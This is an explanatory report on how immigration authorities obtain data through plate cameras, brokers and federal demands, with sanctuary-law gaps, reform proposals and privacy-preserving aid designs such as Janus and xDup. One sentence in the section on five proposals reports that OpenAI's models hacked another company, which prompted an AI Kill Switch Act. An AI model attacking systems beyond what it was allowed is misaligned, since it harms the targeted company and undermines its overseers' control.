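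Wednesday Journal's *State says Flock Safety broke the law* (2025) reports that auditors who sampled 12 local police agencies found that Flock Safety, the country's largest supplier of licence plate cameras, lacked proper safeguards on data sharing and was running a pilot programme with Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias said that CBP had gained access to Illinois cameras in violation of state law, and ordered Flock to cut off the access. Flock then paused its pilots with federal agencies nationwide.

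Giannoulias's office also said that Flock's leaders hadn't known about the pilot. That is a concern, because a company can't apply each state's rules to agencies it doesn't know are using its network.

The finding came from a state official, not a court. It establishes that CBP had access to the data, but not how often the agency searched it or whether it arrested anyone as a result. The breach came to light only because of a dispute about abortion. Drivers don't normally find out when somebody looks up their plates, so an immigrant in Illinois would have had little chance to complain.

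Some Chicago suburbs ended their contracts with Flock, according to ABC7 Chicago's *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*, while Illinois Times reports that Springfield planned to keep its cameras. The television station KTVZ reports that cities in seven states, including Illinois, dropped the company in 2025.

In other places, the police themselves gave federal agencies access to license plate data. Axios' *How Seattle's surveillance could threaten its safe haven promises* (2025) reports that University of Washington researchers found police in their state had shared plate data with hundreds of agencies nationwide, including ICE. A Flock spokeswoman told NPR (2025) that police departments had chosen to give federal agencies access, which is legal in Washington for criminal matters such as human trafficking. ICE didn't answer NPR's questions. California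 bans its police from sending any plate data out of state, but *The US Government Buys Data for Surveillance* (Guillén Febres and Fierro Ruiz, 2024) cites findings that they had shared it with hundreds of outside agencies.

California's ban is easier to enforce than one that depends on the purpose of a search. Once a federal officer has a login, he can look up a car for a smuggling case or for a deportation, and the two searches look the same. An auditor can read the reason the officer entered but may have no way to tell whether it was true.

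### Portland's contracts

In 2017 the city council of Portland, Oregon, declared the city a sanctuary in a resolution that had no legal force. In October 2025 it passed an ordinance that bans city staff from helping any federal agency with immigration enforcement and bans the use of city resources for that purpose. *Surveilled and Sold*, an investigation by Feet in 2 Worlds, a news outlet for immigrant journalists, examined whether the police department's contracts undermine the ordinance.

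Portland police confirmed in January 2026 that they had a contract with Motorola Solutions. Motorola owns Vigilant, a camera company that has sold license plate data to DHS since 2017 through Thomson Reuters, a data broker that collects personal records from many sources and sells access to them. The reporters also obtained an addendum to a police contract with another broker, LexisNexis, in which the department "agrees to submit to LexisNexis Customer Data Contributions". They concluded that Portland's police data end up in databases that ICE can search, and that this violates city and state law.

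The Portland police deny that they take part in the LexisNexis data exchange or that the contract requires them to share license plate or jail-release data. The addendum seems to contradict that denial. But the reporters didn't trace any record from a police computer to an ICE officer, and the conclusion that the city broke the law is their own, not a court's or an auditor's.

The emails Feet in 2 Worlds published are weaker evidence. In 2025, an agent from Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a branch of ICE, sent a Portland police analyst a spreadsheet called "New List HSI Portland Plates". The city blacked out most of the correspondence. The reporters think the list was most likely about immigration because HSI is part of ICE. However, HSI also investigates ordinary crime, and another email the reporters published came from its narcotics and gang group. The police say they work with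 federal agents only on criminal investigations.

Even if the police shared nothing, data brokers could still buy drivers' details from state licensing agencies. Oregon's agency had an active contract with LexisNexis in December 2025. Federal and Oregon law allow these sales. Feet in 2 Worlds reports that California earned about $50 million from licensing data in one year, and Illinois earned $45 million in 2022. ICE spent $97 million on data brokers over 13 years.

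Most sanctuary laws restrict what state and city employees do. When ICE buys a record from a broker, no state employee has helped it, so the purchase may not breach these laws. A state can therefore forbid its police to give ICE an address while its licensing agency sells the same address to a company whose customers include ICE.

### Federal demands and federal money

Federal agencies can also demand records directly. ICE can issue an administrative subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's signature. The California Attorney General advises state agencies that they don't have to comply unless a court orders them to. The Ninth Circuit has ruled that immigration officials can't use these subpoenas to search broadly for information on groups of unidentified people. In the western states the court covers, ICE therefore shouldn't be able to use one to get a list of everyone in a state benefit programme.

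States find it much harder to withhold records when the federal government pays for the programme. The Medicaid transfers gave ICE addresses that California would have withheld. Since May 2025 the Department of Agriculture has also demanded more than five years of food stamp records, including names, Social Security numbers and home addresses. California and several other states went to court, and the case was still pending in July 2026. If a state loses such a case, its own limits on data sharing won't protect the records once the federal government has them.

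Some agencies have tried to make grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement. The federal government can attach conditions to its money only within limits set by Congress and the Constitution. A state that refuses may win in court, but it may have to run a clinic or a school programme without the grant in the meantime.

### Warrants for plate searches

The courts could restrict plate searches even in states with no firewall, but federal judges disagree about whether police need a warrant. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) describes two criminal cases. In Oklahoma, a deputy looked up a car, apparently just because it had a California plate, and received a month of records with more than 50 sightings in several states. Judge Sara Hill called this kind of surveillance indiscriminate and excluded the evidence in October. In November, Judge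 Bill Lewis in Alabama found her reasoning unpersuasive and admitted similar evidence, ruling that drivers on public roads can't expect their movements to be private. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) argues that such challenges are still unlikely to succeed.

Even if Hill's view prevailed, it would do little for Emre, because *Lopez-Mendoza* normally lets immigration judges use illegally obtained evidence.

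### Five proposals

Members of Congress and researchers have proposed several ways to close these gaps. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its session ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

| Proposal | Status | Gap it would mainly narrow |
|---|---|---|
| A warrant requirement for bought data | House passed a bill in April 2024, but it didn't become law; Montana has a narrower state law | Consequences |
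| Limits on face scans by immigration agents | Bill introduced in January 2026, with no further progress by June | Error rates, and to some extent data collection |
| Privacy Act rights for foreign nationals | Model bill published in 2021 | Rules on keeping and using data |
| Restored civil-rights oversight at DHS | Recommended in June 2026 | Consequences |
| Power to suspend automated enforcement systems | Under discussion; a related bill covers only private companies' AI | Error rates |

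The 2024 bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, aimed to stop federal agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. If the bill covered utility records, officers would be less likely to find Emre through his electricity account. It could restrict ICE more than the police, because judges normally issue search warrants for evidence of a crime, and overstaying a visa is usually a civil matter. A strict version would come close to banning bought data in ordinary deportation cases. Some supporters would welcome that, but it makes the bill harder to pass.

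Montana law bars the state's government from buying mobile phone data to avoid needing a warrant. Feet in 2 Worlds notes that the law protects people whatever their immigration status. But a state can't control what a federal agency buys, so the law protects immigrants' phone data from a Montana sheriff and not from ICE.

In October 2026, members of Congress Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban number-plate readers, according to TechSpot's *Federal judge calls Flock search unconstitutional* (2026). A ban would keep the data from both police and brokers, but police would lose a way to find stolen cars.

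The bill on face scans would limit DHS's use of Mobile Fortify. It comes from Bennie Thompson, the congressman who said ICE officials treat a match as definitive. The bill would not make the software more accurate for any group, but fewer scans would mean fewer chances of a false match. Immigrants would benefit most if officers scan them more often than native-born people, which is likely but has not been measured. They would benefit much less if the final law protected only citizens.

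*From the Filing Cabinet to the Cloud* (Gellman, 2021) proposes a complete replacement for the Privacy Act. Gellman, who worked on the original Act as a congressional staff member, wrote the draft as a starting point for debate. It would give foreign nationals the same kinds of rights as citizens, so Emre could see his file and ask for a wrong departure date to be corrected. Anyone could also complain that an agency was breaking the law, without having to prove personal harm in court. The draft adds procedural limits on sharing records with other agencies, which agencies have found easy to justify under the present Act. Many immigrants would still have to find out that a file existed before they could correct it.

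Gibbons-Shapiro wants Congress to restore the staff that DHS's civil-rights office lost in 2025, and to give the office more power to audit and more people who understand surveillance technology. Somebody like the woman arrested in Woodburn could then complain to an official without hiring a lawyer. Members of Congress aren't an adequate substitute. When one of them asked DHS about its surveillance tools, DHS acknowledged a "specific tool" in its April 2026 reply but included none of the documents on safeguards that she had requested. An internal office is also vulnerable, because the department it monitors has already closed it once.

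The last proposal is a way to switch off an enforcement system that is making serious mistakes. Sharma (2026), in *The Immigration Enforcement Hydra Without a Kill Switch*, points out that no such switch exists for automated immigration enforcement. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress proposed after OpenAI's models hacked another company in July, would let the secretary of homeland security shut down certain large private AI models in an emergency, but it doesn't cover the government's own enforcement systems. A court or an independent regulator would be a better choice to control a switch for those than the secretary, who would be judging DHS's own systems. A suspension would prevent further errors during an investigation, though it wouldn't release people already detained.

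None of these proposals would do much about the data that governments collect only from noncitizens, such as visa forms and compulsory border photographs.

### Crime, obstruction and fraud

Opponents say that firewalls protect criminals. California's law has exceptions for this reason. Police may, for example, tell ICE when they will release someone convicted of one of a list of felonies in the past 15 years. But police don't have to share this information, and the general rule against sharing may also protect someone who has committed a crime but hasn't been convicted. Supporters reply that the police can still arrest and prosecute him like anyone else, and that the firewall only makes it harder to deport him.

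They also argue that it helps the police solve crimes. The Values Act states that immigrants who are victims or witnesses become afraid to approach officers when local agencies get involved in immigration enforcement. This explains why the legislature passed the law but doesn't show that it works. PICUM's *Submission to the Secretary General's report on the Human Rights of Migrants* (2023), from a network that campaigns for undocumented migrants, makes the same argument about victims' rights in Europe.

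The best evidence for the firewall argument is indirect. The Cato Institute described a rise in crime against Hispanic people after Secure Communities, which fits the argument. Alsan and Yang's results for sanctuary cities also suggest that local limits can reassure people. Neither result shows what happens to crime when a state adopts a firewall, or how many offenders avoid deportation because of one.

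The Trump administration accuses sanctuary states of illegally obstructing immigration enforcement. Withholding addresses does slow ICE's work, but the Constitution doesn't let the federal government order states to carry out its programmes, and the courts have upheld California's right to refuse. Active obstruction is different, and the Attorney General's policies forbid staff to lie to officers, destroy records or hide anyone.

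The objection about fraud is more practical, because a welfare office may need to know whether an applicant's visa entitles him to a benefit, and usually only the immigration authorities can confirm it. In the United States the office uses SAVE, which DHS runs, so the check gives DHS the applicant's name. A strict reading of ECRI's ban on sharing data about suspected irregular migrants "for any purposes" could rule out some of these checks. A workable firewall would allow them but forbid the immigration authorities to keep the query or use it to find the person. The welfare office could then refuse an ineligible claim without reporting the applicant for deportation.

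## Technical designs that collect and keep less data

A firewall works only while officials obey it, and Medicaid officials sent ICE data that a court had told them to withhold. An agency cannot send data it never collected or has already deleted. Data minimisation means collecting only what a task requires and keeping it only until the task is over.

### The Rohingya register

Many Rohingya, a stateless minority, fled to Bangladesh after a 2017 crackdown in Myanmar. Bangladesh had about 880,000 Rohingya refugees, according to Malay Mail (2021). UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, registered refugees there, collecting photographs, fingerprints and biographical details. UNHCR shared data with Bangladesh, which gave them to Myanmar, according to Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group*. Myanmar was supposed to use the data to consider whom it would take back.

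The criticism comes from Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021), which draws on interviews with 24 refugees. One said that when an official asked whether he agreed to share his data with Myanmar, "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card". UNHCR staff told Human Rights Watch that they hadn't discussed specific risks with refugees before registering them. Biometric Update's *UNHCR shared Rohingya biometric data ‘without consent’* reports that UNHCR denied wrongdoing and said it had explained why it was collecting the data and had put no Rohingya at risk. Twenty-four interviews can't show how many refugees understood what they were agreeing to, but they do show that someone who needs the card may sign without feeling free to refuse.

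In *The UN's refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, Rahman recalls warning in 2017 that such data could drive unwilling repatriation, and that biometric data are almost impossible to get rid of once shared. The organisation that held the register shared the data deliberately, so a smaller register would have helped but stronger encryption would not.

### One database or ten

Hackers are a separate risk. *The Cybersecurity Risk at the Heart of Federal Immigration Enforcement*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that ImmigrationOS creates an "aggregation hazard" because data linked in one place is worth more to an attacker than the same data in scattered files.

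Suppose ten agencies hold a million records each, and each has an independent 5% chance of a breach in a given year. There is about a 40% chance that at least one of them loses its records. If they merge everything into one database with the same 5% risk, the chance of a breach falls to 5%, but a breach exposes all ten million records. The average loss is 500,000 records a year either way. Merging is worse only if it attracts more attacks or makes each stolen record more harmful.

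Linking faces, addresses and number plates in one database probably makes an attack more likely and a breach more harmful, because a foreign intelligence service has more reason to target it and a thief can do more with each record. A single database could in principle be better protected, but CSIS reports that in May 2024 five of DHS's most valuable systems were running without current security authorisation. It also points to the theft of 21.5 million records from the US government's personnel office in 2015. People can change a stolen password but not a fingerprint. Keeping databases separate also gives little protection if one login can search them all.

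### A card in place of a central list

*Not Yet Another Digital ID* (Wang, Lueks and colleagues, 2023) describes a system, developed with the International Committee of the Red Cross, for handing out food without building a file on each family. The system stores the information on a smart card, or token, that the family keeps.

1. **Registration.** Staff decide whether a family qualifies, often with help from village elders. They load a card with the family's entitlement, say five bags of rice a month, a number for cancelling the card, and a signing key that all cards share. The card generates a random secret for the household. Other members of the family can get cards with the same secret.
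2. **Collection.** The distributor's reader sends the card the number of the current round and a list of cancelled cards. If the card is valid, it combines the household secret with the round number to produce a tag, which looks like a random string. It signs the tag and a sealed version of the entitlement. The distributor learns that a genuine card is good for five bags, but gets no name.
3. **A second attempt.** If a daughter arrives that afternoon with her own card, it produces the same tag, because the secret and the round are the same. The distributor already has that tag and refuses. Next month the round number changes, and so does the tag, so the distributor can't use it to connect the family's visits.
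4. **Audit.** The distributor proves how much food families were entitled to collect, without revealing what each family received.

The last step depends on a commitment, a sealed number that the card calculates as

**C = g^m × h^r**

Here m is the number of bags, r is a random number, and g and h are fixed public values. The auditor can't work out m from C alone. Multiplying commitments adds their exponents, so if three families are entitled to 5, 5 and 8 bags, the product contains g^18. The distributor gives the auditor the three commitments, the total of 18 and the sum of the random numbers. The auditor checks the signatures, makes sure no tag appears twice and confirms that both sums match the product. To claim 25 bags, a dishonest distributor would have to find other exponents that give the same product, which the security proof assumes is infeasible.

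The auditor can then compare the 18 bags with what left the warehouse. The method can't detect a family giving its rice to another registered family afterwards.

A collection took under five seconds on a smart card with 512 cancelled households on the list, and most of that time was spent processing the list. Wang and colleagues also built a smartphone version that finished within seconds with 1,024 households on the list.

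The design still needs a register. Registration staff have to know who a family is to decide whether it qualifies, and they keep a list matching households to cancellation numbers. The designers assume that these staff can be trusted with registration data. In the Rohingya case, the registering agency, UNHCR, passed the data on. Tokens might have stopped food distributors from compiling their own files on refugees, but not UNHCR from sharing its register.

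The cards also have to resist tampering. Since they all share a signing key, someone who extracted it from one card could forge others.

A later design lets families choose what to buy. *A Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Digital Wallet for Humanitarian Aid Distribution* (Luvison, Chatel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed package with a budget that a family can spend at several shops. The balances are stored in an encrypted list. In the simplest version, the card downloads the whole list, changes its own family's line, encrypts everything again and sends it back, so the shopkeeper can't see which line changed. A purchase took under ten seconds for programmes of up to 2,000 households, but nearly 20 seconds for about 8,000. A shopkeeper who secretly restored an old copy of the list could tell some families apart, but a card might detect the old copy.

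### Finding duplicates without a readable database

These designs don't stop someone from registering twice under different names. *Combining accountability and privacy* (Koltermann, 2023) explains that the usual remedy is a central fingerprint database, which governments or armed groups could use to identify and persecute recipients.

In *Janus*, EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues (2023) describe a system, also designed with the ICRC, that reveals only whether a person is already registered. One version splits each stored scan into two halves that are useless separately. If part of a scan is 1011, the computer picks a random string, say 0110, as one half. The other half is 1101, which has a 1 wherever 1011 and 0110 differ. The registration office holds one half and a distant headquarters holds the other. When a newcomer arrives, the two computers jointly compare the new scan with all the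 stored ones and give the office a yes or a no. Neither side sees the stored scans. If soldiers seize the office, headquarters can refuse to take part in further searches.

The other two versions keep the scans encrypted or seal them in a protected part of a computer chip.

| Version of Janus | People already registered | Computing time per newcomer | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected chip | 8,000 | Under 0.05 seconds | About 1 KB at most |
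| Encrypted scans, four fingerprints | 8,000 | 4.4 seconds | About 160 MB |
| Encrypted scans, two irises | 8,000 | 40 seconds | About 60 MB |
| Split scans, two irises | 1,000 | 39 seconds | About 1 GB |

The fastest version requires trusting the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have extracted secrets from such chips. EdalatNejad and colleagues recommend encrypted scans for large programmes.

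Hiding the database doesn't make the matching more accurate. If a scan of one iris wrongly matches one stranger in 10,000, a newcomer compared with 10,000 people has a 63% chance of at least one false match, and could lose her food as a result. Requiring both irises to match cuts that chance to about one in 10,000, if the errors for the two eyes are independent. Assuming independent errors would be doubtful for faces, because software mostly confuses people of similar origin and many people in a refugee camp come from the same region. The speed tests used random data instead of real scans, so they didn't measure accuracy.

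The newest system, *xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026), avoids biometrics. It compares names, birth dates and similar details held by different aid organisations, where estimates of duplicate registrations run as high as 15%. The software turns each record into a string of 511 ones and zeros, with similar records producing similar strings. It flags two people as possible duplicates if their strings differ in at most 132 places, which allows for misspelled names. Two computers compare the strings without either having access to the records. Checking 2,048 new registrations against 131,072 old ones would take about three hours, and checking a single newcomer would take about seven to eleven seconds. A committee then examines the full records for each possible duplicate, so a false match exposes an innocent person's details to other organisations.

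xDup missed 0.6% of duplicates in invented records with typical errors. Rausch and colleagues acknowledge that such systems could serve migration enforcement, and that an organisation could use xDup for "privacy-washing", or advertising its cryptography to make a harmful programme look respectable. They argue that xDup adds no new danger because less private systems already exist. This somewhat underestimates the risk, since organisations that now refuse to compare their lists might agree if the method seemed safe.

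### From the laboratory to the food queue

All four papers offer laboratory evidence. The security proofs show what an attacker can't learn if the assumptions hold, and the prototypes show that the calculations are fast enough, but neither can rule out an official keeping a separate spreadsheet of names.

In *Safe Aid*, a 2023 article from EPFL, the Swiss university where the token system originated, an ICRC adviser said the theory and laboratory experiments held up but the organisation still had to do a feasibility study. A year later, Biometric Update's *Decentralized biometric system proposed for privacy in ICRC aid distribution* still called the system a proposal. A real distribution would provide better evidence if outsiders were allowed to take a station's computers and try to reconstruct the list of recipients.

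These designs also rely on the ICRC's unusual legal immunity from demands for data, which a city hospital doesn't have. Janus needs two offices that won't combine their halves of the data, and both have this immunity. That doesn't protect the data from hackers, though. A 2022 attack on the Red Cross exposed data on 515,000 vulnerable people.

### A clinic's intake form

Much of this approach works without advanced cryptography. For example, a hypothetical clinic treats residents for free and bills everyone else, so its receptionist has to check who qualifies for free care.

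| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration status | Visa type and expiry date | No question |
| Proof of entitlement | Copies of passport and residence permit | Receptionist looks at the documents, returns them and records "entitled" |
| Next check | The day the visa expires | Every January, for all patients |
| Country of birth | Reception asks everyone | Doctor asks if it matters for treatment |
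| Contact details | Current and previous addresses | Phone number, plus an address if the patient wants letters |
| Emergency contact | Name, address and relationship | Name and phone number |

If Emre's file said "entitled until 14 June", anyone who read it would know when his visa ran out. Setting the next check in January for everybody, including Joan, avoids this because the date reveals nothing about anyone's visa.

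Recording "not entitled" is more dangerous because a list of those patients could come close to a list of people without legal status. California's health insurance figures, for example, already show a mainly undocumented group separately. The clinic should delete a "not entitled" result once the patient has paid.

Deleting data sooner can greatly reduce how much there is to lose. If 1,000 patients a year show residence permits and the clinic keeps copies for seven years, it ends up with 7,000 copies. If it keeps each copy for only a week, in case of a dispute, it has about 20 at any time.

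The clinic can also encrypt addresses, medical notes and bills with separate keys, so that a thief who steals the billing key can't read the notes. An access log records who opened which file and when, so a manager could notice that an employee had looked up Emre on a day when he had no appointment. The log also reveals when Emre did have appointments, so it needs its own deletion date.

A more ambitious version would solve a problem with SAVE, which reveals to DHS whom a welfare office is checking. The smartphone version of the token system uses credentials that let a phone prove an authority has approved a claim. The authority and the checker can't work out whose phone it was, even together. An immigration office could issue Emre a credential for "entitled to care" and never find out where he used it. But native-born patients like Joan would have to carry one too, because otherwise showing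 it would mark him as an immigrant.

This makes fraud harder to detect, because if a forged permit fools the receptionist, an auditor has no copy to check. The clinic could keep copies for a random one in 50 patients for a month so that an auditor could estimate how often this happens.

### What the new form can't prevent

The clinic controls only its own records. If a public insurer requires an address with every bill, the insurer will have the address even if the clinic deletes its own copy. Medical notes can also reveal a patient's immigration status. A doctor may write that a patient is sleeping badly before an immigration hearing, and a language model can search thousands of notes for similar remarks.

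People in small groups are hard to anonymise. If only one patient needs a Mixtec interpreter, removing her country of birth from the file doesn't conceal much. The food tokens have a similar weakness, since their privacy proof covers only families with equal entitlements. If only one family is entitled to nine bags, it is recognisable every month.

No technical design can stop a government with the legal power to do so from ordering the clinic to ask about immigration status. Patients would at least have a chance to learn of the new question before answering it, unlike the Medicaid enrollees whose old answers went to ICE. The timing of deletion also matters. Routine deletion under a published schedule is very different from shredding files after an officer has asked for them, which may be a crime.

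Deleting records sometimes hurts the people it is meant to protect. An immigrant who has to prove ten years' residence may need old clinic records, so the clinic should offer patients copies before deleting the originals.

Collecting less data also makes discrimination harder to find. A clinic that doesn't know where its patients were born can't tell whether immigrants wait longer for a scan. An aid organisation couldn't tell whether xDup wrongly flags people with certain kinds of names more often unless somebody recorded their origins. The Dutch student-grant auditors solved this problem by using totals from the national statistics office, but a clinic with 30 immigrant patients is too small for that. It could run an occasional anonymous survey, but the woman who speaks Mixtec might again be easy to recognise.
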